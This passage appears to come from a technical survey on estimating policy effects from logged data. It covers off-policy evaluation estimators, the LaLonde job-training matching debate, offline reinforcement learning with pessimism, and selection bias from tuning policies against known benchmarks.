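Testing these methods requires knowing the right answer, so researchers mostly use simulations. The table below shows results from the survey's home-visit test, with 2,000 trajectories of 16 steps, and from a simulation of sepsis treatment in intensive care in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026). Bias is the average error, and RMSE (root mean squared error) is the typical size of the error, including chance variation. The two tests use different scales, so their numbers can't be compared.

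| Method | Home visits: bias | Home visits: RMSE | Intensive care: bias | Intensive care: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | +0.13 | 1.56 | +0.03 | 0.41 |
| Per-decision | 0.00 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Weighted | +0.05 | 0.46 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Fitted values | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust | −0.02 | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.35 |

Fitted values did best in the home-visit test, where the model could represent the simulated families exactly. In the intensive-care test, they did far worse than weighted importance sampling. The policy's true value was 0.83, but fitted Q evaluation estimated it at about 0.51. The estimates had a spread of only 0.02 between runs, so repeating the analysis on new logs would give nearly the same wrong answer.

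Importance sampling has the opposite fault. Xie and colleagues tested it in a second sepsis simulation, using 5,000 trajectories of just five steps, with outcomes ranging from −1 for death to +1 for discharge. Its RMSE was 2.14, larger than the whole range of possible outcomes.

Over many steps, a doubly robust estimate can be unbiased but still inaccurate. The survey deliberately used wrong models in the home-visit simulation, with 500 trajectories of 16 steps. As the theory predicts, the doubly robust estimate had no detectable bias as long as one model was right. But its RMSE was 0.76 with both models right and 6.42 with the wrong action probabilities. Fitted values from a wrong model had an RMSE of 0.41, so in a log of this size a somewhat biased method was more accurate than an unbiased one. With enough data, the unbiased method would be more accurate, because more data reduces variance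 but not bias.

Errors in the action probabilities matter especially for logs of human behaviour, because evaluators have to estimate the behaviour policy, often with the same kind of model that imitation learning uses. If each estimated probability is 5% too high, the errors multiply to a factor of about 2.7 over 20 steps. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) estimates doctors' choices by behaviour cloning and mixes in 5% uniformly random action so that no probability is close to zero. It reports four estimates of each policy's value, because the methods balance bias and variance differently.

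Another common precaution is to *clip* the weights, which means capping them at a maximum. This limits the influence of any one trajectory, but it gives too little weight to the trajectories that are most typical of the target policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) clips the cumulative weights, repeats the analysis without clipping as a check, and restricts the policies it evaluates to treatments with enough overlap in the log.

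*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) addresses an easier question by evaluating a chatbot's choices one turn at a time, so there is only one decision to reweight. It caps the ratios at 50, which affects at most 0.29% of them. The result is the value of changing a single reply in conversations that the old policy had shaped up to that point. The paper does not claim to measure a policy's long-run value.

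Even when the probabilities of the logged choices are known, an estimate can be too imprecise to show whether an action has an effect. The survey describes an analysis of HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that sent or withheld activity suggestions at random, five times a day for 42 days. The researchers weighted situations rather than whole trajectories. They estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps to the half hour after each decision, or 22% of the average. But with only 37 participants in the analysis, the 95% interval included zero.

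### Agents whose actions are text

Evaluators of agents based on language models often replay a log without reweighting the logged choices. To judge whether a company should switch models partway through a task, they insert the second model's recorded outputs and assume the rest of the run would have stayed the same. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption by pausing runs of a coding agent, rebuilding its environment at that point, and continuing with either the same model or a different one.

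After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps matched what happened, compared with 27% to 74% when the same model continued. Gonuguntla also tried predicting the result of each switch from the second model's own log. The predictions missed all three successes that the switches produced and included two that never happened. There were only five such cases, because the two small models solved almost none of the tasks, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that the runs diverged.

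Reweighting would be the standard correction, but these runs could last 50 steps, and each action was a free-form command. Two models may write different commands that do the same thing, so exact matches are rare even when the models behave alike. Treating equivalent actions as one can recover some of the lost overlap. Xie and colleagues did this for a recommender that picks eight videos in sequence, where the reward depends on which videos it picks but not on their order. Weighting by the set instead of the sequence reduced the RMSE from 12.3 to 1.75. To do the same for an agent's commands, someone would first have to decide which ones are equivalent.

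In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid computing weights by training a simulator on logged runs. The new agent then acts in the simulator, which produces an observation before each of the agent's actions. The agent's action probabilities also steer the simulator towards situations it would be likely to reach. In tests on several multi-turn tasks, the method ranked agents more accurately than the standard estimators. Like fitted Q evaluation, it trades variance for a risk of bias because, as Liu and colleagues note, errors in the simulated observations can still carry over from one step to the next.

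## Which cases are in the data

None of these methods can make up for cases that are missing from the log. In the job-training debate, the choice of cases changed the results by thousands of dollars. Researchers have drawn three samples of men from the same experiment, each with its own benchmark. Smith and Todd (2003) drew the third in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, which re-examined Dehejia and Wahba's success with matching.

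| Sample | Trainees | Controls | Benchmark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | 297 | 425 | $886 | $476 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | 185 | 260 | $1,794 | $633 |
| Smith and Todd | 108 | 142 | $2,717 | $956 |

LaLonde left out men who entered the programme before January 1976 or were still in it in January 1978. Other men were already missing from the data because they had skipped follow-up interviews or because the evaluators could only afford to interview a random sample of the group.

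Dehejia and Wahba wanted two years of past earnings for each man. Trainees' earnings often dip just before they join a programme, so a single year can make them look worse off than they usually are. But the evaluators had asked about the months before each man's random assignment, not calendar years, so the period from 13 to 24 months before assignment is 1974 for a man assigned in January 1976 but 1975 for a man assigned a year later.

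According to Calónico and Smith, Dehejia and Wahba handled this by keeping all the men from the January to April 1976 draws and, from the later draws, only men with no earnings in the 13-to-24-month period. This makes sense if men without earnings in that period had probably earned nothing in 1974 either. Smith and Todd did not want to treat men differently according to their past earnings, so they kept only the men from the January to April draws.

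These rules keep the comparison between trainees and controls valid because they use only facts settled before the draw. The draw could not have changed a man's past earnings or the month he entered it, so trainees and controls with the same history still differ only by chance. A rule based on later events could bias the comparison. If a researcher kept only men with jobs in 1978, for example, the programme would have influenced who was in the sample.

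LaLonde's sample, from which the other two come, falls slightly short of this standard because some men skipped interviews or stayed on the programme after the draw. The trainees and controls in Dehejia and Wahba's subset also differ suspiciously in one respect. Of the trainees, 71% had dropped out of high school, compared with 83% of the controls. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in a given characteristic less than once in a hundred draws.

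The three benchmarks differ partly by chance, because their standard errors are large. The programme may also have helped some men more than others. Imbens and Xu note that the men in Dehejia and Wahba's subset had worse work records than LaLonde's full sample. The subset makes up about 62% of the full sample, so if the effect was $1,794 in the subset and $886 overall, it must have been roughly −$600 for the men left out. This figure is too imprecise to show that the programme harmed anyone, but it does mean that $1,794 is a benchmark for the subset and not for the whole programme.

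### One method on three samples

Smith and Todd found that matching estimates were highly sensitive to both the sample and the variables in the propensity score. Matching came close to the benchmark for Dehejia and Wahba's sample of men but not for the other two samples.

Estimates in *Practical propensity score matching* (Dehejia, 2005) show the size of the problem. Dehejia fitted propensity models to the Dehejia–Wahba men, and the table below applies those models to all three samples. The bias is each estimate minus its sample's benchmark.

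| Sample | CPS estimate | Bias | PSID estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba | $1,589 | −$205 | $1,869 | +$75 |
| LaLonde | −$1,419 | −$2,305 | −$37 | −$923 |
| Smith and Todd | $184 | −$2,533 | $1,494 | −$1,223 |

The standard errors of these estimates range from about $700 to $1,570, so the PSID biases could be largely chance, but the CPS biases are harder to explain that way. Dehejia objects that each sample needs its own propensity model, which concerns the choice of models rather than cases.

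Calónico and Smith suggest a reason the early entrants were harder to match. Dehejia and Wahba's rule added men with no earnings and left out later entrants who had some, so their sample has more men who were out of work throughout the period before the programme. The rule was sensible and did not use the outcomes, but it seems to have made the test easier.

Smith and Todd got better results from *difference-in-differences matching*, which matches people on the propensity score but compares the growth in their earnings instead of the level:

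effect = average over trainees i of [growthᵢ − Σⱼ w(i, j) × growthⱼ],

where j runs over the survey members and the weight w(i, j) is larger for those whose scores are close to the trainee's. Smith and Todd think it worked here because, like LaLonde's growth comparisons, it cancels fixed differences, such as those in where people lived and how their earnings were measured.

### Splitting the bias into three parts

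Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues (1998), in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, worked out how much of the bias comes from having the wrong cases. They used a later experiment, on training under the Job Training Partnership Act, for which researchers had also collected data on eligible people who did not take part. They compared 508 men from the control group with 388 eligible non-participants at four training centres. Neither group received the training, so any gap between their average earnings is bias.

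Let W = 1 stand for the experimental controls, W = 0 for the non-participants, and Y(0) for earnings without training. The total gap is

B = E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0] = B₁ + B₂ + B₃.

- B₁ comes from missing overlap. It is the contribution to the first average of men with no counterpart among the non-participants, minus the contribution to the second average of non-participants with no counterpart among the controls.
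- B₂ comes from wrong weighting. Some kinds of men appear in both groups, but in different proportions. Summing over these kinds, B₂ = Σₓ E[Y(0) | W = 0, x] × [P(x | W = 1) − P(x | W = 0)].
- B₃ comes from unrecorded differences. It is the gap that remains between men who look alike in the records: Σₓ {E[Y(0) | W = 1, x] − E[Y(0) | W = 0, x]} × P(x | W = 1), again over the kinds that appear in both groups.

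In the refund desk example, the whole bias of −24 points is B₂. B₁ is zero because the refunded and refused groups both include angry and calm customers, and B₃ is zero because nothing unrecorded matters. Without refunds, 40% of angry customers and 80% of calm ones would stay. Angry customers make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so B₂ is 40 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 80 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −24.

In the training data, Heckman and colleagues found the following averages over the 18 months after random assignment, in dollars of earnings per month:

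| Part of the bias | Amount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing overlap (B₁) | +218 | 38 |
| Wrong weighting (B₂) | −584 | – |
| Unrecorded differences (B₃) | +23 | – |
| Total | −342 | 47 |

Most of the bias therefore came from including men who were not comparable and from weighting the comparable men incorrectly. These two errors biased the estimate in opposite directions, so an analyst who corrected only the weighting would have changed the bias from −$342 to about +$240.

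The unrecorded differences look small beside the total but large beside the effect of the training, which raised earnings by only $44 a month in the experiment. Only about 60% of the controls had counterparts among the non-participants, and for those men the average bias was $38, or 87% of that effect. This average has a standard error of $63, so by itself it is compatible with no bias. However, Heckman and colleagues also tested the assumptions behind matching more directly, and rejected them.

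They then made the comparison group worse on purpose. They took controls from Jersey City and Providence and compared them with non-participants from Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne. The biases, again in dollars per month, were:

| Method | All four centres | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | +47 | −216 |
| Matching with regression adjustment | +39 | −175 |
| Difference-in-differences matching | +67 | −157 |
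| Difference-in-differences matching with regression adjustment | +52 | −69 |

Comparing growth gave no advantage when the men in both groups came from the same four places, but reduced the bias when they came from different cities. That fits Smith and Todd's explanation of their result. But the samples are small, with standard errors of about $60 to $125, and even the best method in the right-hand column has a bias larger than the programme's effect. Heckman and colleagues concluded that any method does much better when the comparison group comes from the same labour market and answers the same questionnaire.

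### The women's sample

Nobody could check whether these lessons also held for the women in LaLonde's study, because the data file had been lost. Calónico and Smith rebuilt it from the original surveys. They matched the number of women in the experiment exactly, but their comparison groups were larger than LaLonde's. The group of PSID women who had received welfare in 1975, for example, had 188 members instead of 173.

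This small change affected the bias of LaLonde's age-adjusted growth comparison, which was $1,509 with that group and about $500 with the rebuilt data. Calónico and Smith could not fully explain the difference in group size, which may come from a later release of the survey or from an error in LaLonde's work or their own. They also found signs that LaLonde's PSID group for men contains duplicate records.

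Matching did not outperform regression for women, although Dehejia and Wahba had found that it did for men. With all the PSID women, matching reduced the bias from −$4,237 to $984, but an ordinary regression that included 1975 earnings had a bias of only −$166. With the women on welfare, the bias was $625 for matching and −$196 for regression. Calónico and Smith think this is because the trainees and the survey women overlapped more to begin with than the men did, which made the problem easier.

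The choice of sample also had opposite effects for men and women. Among men, the early entrants gave the largest biases and Dehejia and Wahba's subset the smallest. Among women, the early entrants gave the smallest biases, and a subset modelled on Dehejia and Wahba's gave larger biases than LaLonde's full sample. The rules for selecting both subsets of women were loosened to cover all of 1976, because so few women entered in the first four months. Although these differences are small compared with their standard errors, a researcher who used the men's results to choose a sample of women would have chosen badly.

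### Trimming to the overlap

Imbens and Xu asked what happens when the analyst removes the cases without counterparts before estimating anything. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Pool the trainees, the experimental controls and the survey members, and estimate each person's probability of having been in the experiment.
2. Drop everyone whose probability is too high for the survey to offer counterparts. For Dehejia and Wahba's men the cut-off was 0.9 with the CPS, where only four survey men scored higher, and 0.8 with the PSID, where only nine did.
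3. Re-estimate the propensity scores, and match each remaining trainee to one survey member.
4. Calculate a new benchmark from the trainees and experimental controls who remain.

They then applied nine methods, from linear regression to doubly robust estimators built on machine learning. The table gives the lowest and highest of the nine estimates reported in the *Online Supplementary Materials for Imbens and Xu (2025)*.

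| Sample | Benchmark before trimming | Estimates | Benchmark after trimming | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia–Wahba men, CPS | $1,794 | $1,023 to $1,729 | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 |
| Dehejia–Wahba men, PSID | $1,794 | $4 to $2,438 | $306 | −$2,038 to −$1,429 |
| LaLonde's men, CPS | $886 | −$946 to −$271 | $802 | −$604 to −$330 |
| LaLonde's men, PSID | $886 | −$2,782 to −$692 | $569 | −$4,688 to −$3,153 |
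| Women, PSID | $821 | $775 to $1,229 | $785 | $359 to $673 |

Trimming brought the methods' estimates closer together in every row except the first. In the first row, the nine estimates were as spread out as before, but even the unadjusted difference in earnings went from −$8,498 to $1,484.

But the methods often gave similar wrong estimates. After trimming, the benchmark lies within the range of estimates only in the first row. In the other four rows, all nine estimates are too low, and for the men they have the wrong sign. Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Imbens and Xu note that the PSID estimates for Dehejia and Wahba's men do not differ significantly from the benchmark of $306, and the same is true of the women's estimates.

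Trimming removes the part of the bias due to missing overlap, and all nine methods then try to correct the weighting. None of them can remove the part due to unrecorded differences, so they share that error and can agree while still being wrong. Placebo tests suggest that such differences are present in these data, including in the CPS sample that gave good estimates. Imbens and Xu warn that this success may have given researchers false confidence.

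Trimming also changes which men the estimate describes. With the PSID, it removed 105 of the 185 trainees, and the experimental benchmark fell from $1,794 to $306. If the two groups lost men in similar proportions, the experiment's estimate for the men removed was about $2,900. The survey had no counterparts for these men, who seem to have gained the most. An analyst without an experiment would not have known this, and might have reported a small effect for the remaining men as if it applied to everyone.

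### Effects for each type of trainee

A programme manager deciding only whether to keep a programme can use its average effect. A policy chooses an action in each case, so training one requires an estimate of how the effect varies between cases. The usual target is the *conditional average effect*, which is the average effect among people with the same recorded features.

Imbens and Xu estimated this for each trainee's features in Dehejia and Wahba's sample, once from the experiment and once with the survey men in place of the controls. The estimates ranged as follows:

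| Data | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −$236 | $3,817 |
| CPS | −$5,667 | $7,102 |
| PSID | −$8,422 | $4,870 |
| Experiment, trimmed to match the CPS | −$218 | $4,324 |
| CPS, trimmed | −$2,877 | $5,758 |
| PSID, trimmed | −$5,088 | $1,571 |

The analysis that produced the CPS estimates got the average effect nearly right because its errors for different types of men largely cancelled. Some estimates were thousands of dollars too high and others thousands too low. Trimming brought the CPS estimates roughly into line with the experimental ones, but most of the trimmed PSID estimates were negative. Results were also poor for LaLonde's full sample of men and for the women. The experimental estimates are only a rough standard, since each type of trainee includes few men and the estimates are therefore uncertain too.

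Errors of this kind do not cancel when a policy relies on individual estimates. Suppose an agency used the untrimmed CPS estimates to offer places only to men whom the programme seemed to help. More than a quarter of the trainees had negative estimates, so the agency would turn away at least 47 of the 185. In the experiment, no type of trainee had an estimated loss of more than $236. If the men turned away would have gained the average $1,794, the policy would cost about $450 per trainee, averaged over all 185, even though the average estimate was accurate.

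### Actions nobody took

An agent that learns from a log may also have to evaluate actions that people rarely or never took. Suppose the company wants its agent to consider sending a replacement product, which the staff never did. The propensity score for this action is zero for every customer, so the log has no cases to reweight or match. A model that predicts retention from mood and action will still give an estimate for replacements, by extrapolating from refunds and refusals. LaLonde's regressions extrapolated in the same way for trainees who had no counterparts in the surveys.

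The analyst of a training programme can drop such cases and report an effect for the rest. An agent has to answer every waiting customer, but it can choose only among actions that the log covers for customers of that kind. The drawback is similar to that of trimming, because the agent will never learn whether a replacement would have worked better than anything the staff tried.

Tutorial videos, such as those used in *VideoAgentTrek*, leave out some situations as well as some actions. Few people publish tutorials in which they fail, so an agent trained on tutorials will see few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

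### Keeping only the successes

Developers can also choose the cases themselves, by deleting the failures from a log and training an agent to imitate the rest. This is often called *filtered behaviour cloning*. Bayes' rule gives the policy that it produces:

P(action | situation, success) = P(action | situation) × P(success | situation, action) / P(success | situation).

The filtered policy takes an action more often than people did if that action succeeded more often than average in the same situation. It cannot learn an action that nobody took, because the first factor is then zero.

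At the refund desk, filtering leaves the 650 customers who stayed. Of the 240 angry ones, 200 had received refunds, so the agent refunds 83% of angry customers, compared with 80% for the staff. Of the 410 calm ones, 90 had received refunds, so the agent refunds 22% of calm customers, compared with 20% for the staff. Both changes are in the right direction, but retention rises only from 65% to 65.3%, when always refunding would achieve 70%. The gain is small because most customers would have done the same thing with or without a refund. Filtering has a larger effect when the action determines whether the outcome is a success.

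Filtering has three drawbacks. The first is that it removes hard cases, because they fail more often. Angry customers make up half of the full log but only 37% of the filtered log. That doesn't matter for a two-row table, but a model that must learn from the filtered log will have fewer examples of the cases where it needs them most.

Filtering can also favour lucky outcomes. Suppose the staff give half the customers a voucher that always leads to $20 of later sales, and give the other half a voucher that leads to $100 one time in ten and otherwise to nothing. If the company keeps the best 5% of its log, every remaining case will involve the second voucher. An agent that copies those cases will give everyone the second voucher, and sales will average $10 per customer instead of the $20 from the first voucher.

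Filtering does not remove confounding. Of the 650 customers who stayed, 290 (45%) had refunds, compared with 50% of all customers. If the log lacks the mood column, an agent trained only on the customers who stayed therefore gives fewer refunds than the staff did, and retention falls to 64.5%.

### Penalising actions with little data

Offline reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. It estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate, which makes rare actions especially risky. Suppose the log contains one common reply, which staff used with 400 customers and after which 65% stay, and nine rare replies, which staff used with four customers each and which have a true retention rate of 60%. The chance that all four customers stay after a given rare reply is 0.6⁴ = 13%, so there is a 71% chance that at least one of the nine has a perfect record. The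 chance that at least three of the four customers stayed after at least one of the rare replies, making it look better than the common reply, is over 99%. An agent that picks the reply with the highest observed retention will therefore almost always pick a rare one and do worse than the staff.

The problem grows when an agent makes many decisions. A common way to learn the best policy is to work backwards, as fitted Q evaluation does, but to assume that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next situation:

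q(s, a) ≈ average of [reward + maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)].

Taking the maximum tends to select whichever action the model overrates. That error becomes part of the target for the step before, where the agent takes another maximum. If each maximum adds two percentage points of error, the estimate at the start of a 20-message conversation will be about 40 points too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the overrated action and correct its estimate from the result, but an agent that learns from a fixed log can't.

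The standard remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering an action's estimated value more when there is less data on it. One simple penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log. This penalty is 5 percentage points for the common reply and 50 for each rare one. The common reply then scores about 60%, and a rare reply with a perfect record scores 50%, so the agent chooses the common one.

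Counting works only if the same situations recur. With screens or free text, almost every situation is new, so the methods penalise rare actions indirectly. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method from 2020, adds a term to the training objective that lowers high value estimates and raises the estimates for actions in the log. Other methods keep the agent's policy close to an estimate of the behaviour policy, or compute values only from actions that people took.

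A short argument shows what pessimism achieves. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and let L(π) be an estimate low enough that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. If the agent chooses the policy π̂ with the highest L, then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) = J(π) − [J(π) − L(π)].

The chosen policy can therefore be worse than π by at most the amount in brackets, which is the penalty on π. If the log covers one good policy well, that penalty is small, and the agent will do nearly as well as that policy or better, however poorly the log covers the others. Jiang and Xie's 2025 survey calls this condition *single-policy coverage* and distinguishes it from the much stronger *all-policy coverage*, which requires the log to cover every policy the agent might consider. Human logs seldom meet the stronger condition, but they can meet the weaker one if some of the staff sometimes did the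 right thing.

The argument requires L to be a lower bound, and penalties based on the amount of data guarantee this only if unconfoundedness holds. In the refund log without the mood column, refunds and refusals each appear 500 times, so each gets a penalty of 4.5 points. Refunds score 58 − 4.5 = 53.5% and refusals score 72 − 4.5 = 67.5%. A pessimistic agent would stop giving refunds, just as the naive one did, because the log contains plenty of data on both actions and the penalty does not depend on why people chose them.

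## Choosing a model without seeing the experimental answer

After choosing the cases, an analyst still has to choose a *specification*, meaning which variables go into the model and in what form. When the two groups are very different, this choice alone can determine whether a programme seems to help or harm.

*Matching Methods in Practice* (Imbens, 2014) compares two models that predict what Dehejia and Wahba's 185 trainees would have earned in 1978 without the programme. Both are fitted to the PSID men and use only 1975 earnings. The first is a straight line with an intercept of $5,600 and a slope of 0.84. The trainees earned about $1,530 on average in 1975, so it predicts an average of 5,600 + 0.84 × 1,530, or about $6,880. The second predicts an average of $2,810. It uses the logarithm of 1975 earnings, so an extra dollar in 1975 changes the prediction more for a poor man than for a rich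 one.

The trainees actually earned about $6,350. According to the first model, the programme therefore lowered their earnings by about $500 a year, and according to the second it raised them by about $3,500. The experimental estimate was an increase of $1,794.

The models disagree because the middle half of the PSID men earned between $9,840 and $24,500 in 1975, while the middle half of the trainees earned between $0 and $1,820. The survey men determine the shape of both curves at the higher earnings, but the prediction depends on the curves at the trainees' lower earnings. Measures of fit help little because they mostly reflect how well a model predicts the earnings of men unlike the trainees. LaLonde had already found that goodness-of-fit tests gave little guidance on which models to trust.

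### When to stop searching

Most analysts try several specifications before settling on one, a practice called a *specification search*. Its danger depends on how the analyst decides when to stop. Suppose an analyst knows the experimental answer and stops once an estimate comes close to it. Five of LaLonde's 42 estimates for men were within $500 of the experimental answer. If each new specification independently had the same 12% chance of coming that close, an analyst who tried 20 would have a 92% chance of at least one success. That success would be no reason to expect the chosen model to work on another programme.

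A safer rule would reject bad models without using the experimental result. Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing Among Alternative Nonexperimental Methods For Estimating The Impact Of Social Programs*, proposed simple specification tests for this purpose. One was LaLonde's check, which rejects any model that estimates an effect on earnings from before the programme. When Heckman and Hotz reanalysed the Supported Work data, their tests eliminated the models whose estimates were inconsistent with the experimental result.

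But after rejecting the worst models, the analyst still has to choose among the rest. Imbens and Xu explain that many estimators fitted the data reasonably well while relying on different assumptions, and there was no clear way to choose between them using the tests. They think this is why few later researchers took up the approach.

A made-up example shows how two such models can differ. Suppose trainees and survey men both earned $6,000 a year until 1974. In 1975 the trainees' earnings fell to $3,000, and after the programme they earned $5,000, while the survey men still earned $6,000. If the trainees would have stayed at $3,000 without the programme, it raised their earnings by $2,000. If they would have recovered to $6,000, it lowered their earnings by $1,000. Both assumptions fit every figure from before the programme, so no test on those figures can show which is right.

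A biased model can also pass by chance. If the test has a standard error of $1,000, a model with a true bias of $1,500 passes at the usual 5% level about two-thirds of the time.

### Searching for balance

Dehejia and Wahba used a different stopping rule. They kept adding squares and products of the recorded features to the propensity model until tests found no significant difference between the trainees and the survey men within any band of scores.

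This rule never uses 1978 earnings, and it excluded some worse models. When Dehejia and Wahba removed the extra terms, their stratified and matched estimates ranged from $835 to $2,291. The rule would have rejected these simpler models because Dehejia and Wahba could not find bands that balanced the features under them.

However, the rule can't detect that an important variable is missing. Without 1974 earnings, the stratified estimates from the three PSID groups fell to between −$1,023 and $482. The rule also doesn't lead to a single model. *Propensity Score Matching and Variations on the Balancing Test* (Lee, 2005) points out that two papers by Dehejia and Wahba and a later one by Dehejia alone used three different specifications for the same trainees and PSID men. All three pass the same balance test, but they keep 1,331, 1,243 and 1,458 of the 2,675 men as comparable to the trainees.

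The result also depends on which balance test the analyst uses. Lee took the specification from Dehejia and Wahba's 1999 paper, matched each trainee to the nearest survey man, and measured the remaining gap in each feature as a percentage of its typical standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a gap above 20% is large. The gap was 32% for dropping out of high school, 20% for being black, and 26% for being Hispanic, up from 13% before matching. But when Lee used the same scores to compare each trainee with a weighted average of many survey men, every gap was below 10%.

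Tests within bands can also raise false alarms and miss real differences. An analyst who tests eight features in six bands makes 48 comparisons, and at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms even if the balance is perfect. The tests are weakest in bands with very few survey men, where good matches are hardest to find, because even a large difference there may not be statistically significant.

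### Six estimates close to the benchmark

In a 2005 reply to Smith and Todd, Dehejia blamed the large biases in two of the three samples on propensity models designed for the third. In those two samples, the models always left the share of black men unbalanced, and sometimes education or marital status as well.

Dehejia then chose a new model for each of the six pairings of a sample with a survey by checking balance. As a test of sensitivity, Dehejia also applied each model to the samples it was not designed for:

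| Sample | Benchmark | CPS, own model | CPS, other samples' models | PSID, own model | PSID, other samples' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | $886 | $880 | −$1,419, −$473 | $863 | −$37, $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,283, $1,867 | $1,869 | $1,313, $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | $2,717 | $2,705 | −$77, $184 | $2,711 | $417, $1,494 |

Every pairing gives an estimate within about $200 of the benchmark when it uses its own model. With the other models, the estimates for Dehejia and Wahba's men stay fairly close to the benchmark, but those for the other two samples do not.

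Small changes to the model can cause these swings. Two of the CPS models contain the same seven basic variables. The one for Dehejia and Wahba's men adds the product of race and age. The one for Smith and Todd's men adds the square of 1974 earnings and a term for high-school dropouts who earned nothing in 1975. Switching from the second model to the first lowers the estimate for Smith and Todd's men from $2,705 to $184.

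Four of the six estimates in the "own model" columns are within $25 of their benchmarks, although their standard errors range from $817 to $1,474. Even an unbiased estimate with a standard error of $817 would fall within $6 of the true effect less than 1% of the time. Searching for a model that gives good balance doesn't explain why the estimates are so close, because that search doesn't use the benchmark. They could be close by luck, or because someone who knew the benchmark chose the model, even if that person tried to ignore it. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

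A second check by Dehejia suggests that a typical balanced model would have done worse. Dehejia considered every model with up to four squares or products of the eight features, more than 30,000 in all, and kept those that largely balanced the features within six bands. Dehejia then took the ten that scored best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra terms. For Dehejia and Wahba's men, the ten estimates clustered around the benchmark. For LaLonde's men they were neither close to it nor centred on it, and for Smith and Todd's men they were about $1,000 too low.

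### A method that flags its own failures?

No method can remove every bias, but Dehejia concluded from these checks that this one works in the sense that matters, because an analyst can tell when it is failing. A careful researcher without a benchmark would see that the estimates for LaLonde's and Smith and Todd's men were unstable and refuse to use them. The same researcher would accept the estimates for Dehejia and Wahba's men, which were stable and also accurate. Dehejia added that he and Wahba had never promised a method that always works.

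Dehejia rejected Smith and Todd's results because their models were unbalanced, but the swapped models in the table were not chosen to balance the samples they were applied to either. Dehejia grants that instability counts against the method only if the alternative models balance the features about as well. The check with ten balanced models is therefore better evidence, but it gave a less clear warning. For Smith and Todd's men, the ten estimates were closer together than those from the swapped models, so an analyst might have trusted them despite an error of about $1,000.

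In their rejoinder, which Lee quotes, Smith and Todd agreed that balance tests help in choosing a propensity model, but objected that several versions of the test exist and that little is known about how each performs or how they compare. Dehejia accepted in a later postscript that there was no consensus on which to use. Calónico and Smith later wrote that Smith and Todd's work had reduced enthusiasm for matching.

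The two sides mostly agree on the numbers but dispute whether a method succeeds when it produces a warning instead of an estimate. A warning is useful to an agency that would otherwise act on a wrong estimate, but the agency still doesn't learn what the programme did for LaLonde's 297 trainees. The evidence that the warning is reliable is also weak, because it comes from three overlapping samples of one experiment, and Dehejia knew all three benchmarks.

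Lee asks what would have happened if the experimental result had been secret and several economists had estimated it with propensity scores, each choosing their own balance test. The question is hard to answer with these data because the result is now so well known.

### Picking one policy from many

Developers who train agents on a log have to make a similar choice. Training algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that the developer fixes in advance, such as the size of the penalty on rare actions. A developer who trains with twenty different combinations of settings gets twenty policies and has to pick one.

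For an agent that only imitates the staff, the developer can set aside part of the log and check how well each policy predicts the staff's choices there. That doesn't work for an agent meant to improve on the staff, because the best policy may disagree with them. The developer can instead use the set-aside data to make an off-policy estimate of each policy's value, and choose the policy with the highest estimate.

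Any fault in the estimates carries over to this selection. If the refund log lacks the mood column, for example, the developer would again pick the policy of never refunding.

Selection also adds a bias of its own. If Vₖ is the true value of policy k and V̂ₖ is an unbiased estimate of it, then

E[maxₖ V̂ₖ] ≥ maxₖ Vₖ,

because the policy with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was positive. Suppose twenty policies would all keep 65% of customers, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the twenty estimates will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, or 70.6%. The company would expect to gain more than five points by switching to a policy that is no better than the others. If some estimates are noisier than others, the choice itself also suffers, because noisy estimates are more likely to come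 out on top, as with the rare replies.

The developer can correct the reported figure by setting aside a third, separate part of the log and using it only to re-evaluate the chosen policy. That estimate would average 65%. But if the developer picks another policy because the result is disappointing, the third part has also been used for selection. A fresh part of the log also doesn't remove an error present throughout the log, such as confounding by mood.

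### Tuning with the answer in view

Researchers test most offline methods on simulated tasks, so they often avoid these problems by running every candidate policy in the simulator and keeping the best one. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that many papers present results after extensive tuning of this kind, often without documenting it.

Choosing the policy that scores highest after many trials in the simulator amounts to consulting the benchmark. The effect differs from that of an economist searching for a known number, because the chosen policy really is good at the task. But it is a mistake to credit this result to the log and the algorithm alone, since it also required the trials. A hospital or a refund desk that chose an offline method to avoid such trials could not expect to match it.

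Jackson and colleagues therefore count the trials. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, and do not allow the range to change from one dataset to the next. Their test has four steps:

1. Train 20 policies on a dataset, with settings drawn at random from the range.
2. Run each policy many times to find its true average score.
3. Draw eight of the policies and simulate a developer who can afford a limited number of trial runs. Each trial gives one noisy score for one policy, and a standard rule decides which policy to try next.
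4. Record the true average score of the policy that looks best after each trial. Repeat the simulation 500 times with different draws.

The result is a curve of a method's performance against the number of trials. Earlier papers typically reported only performance with unlimited trials.

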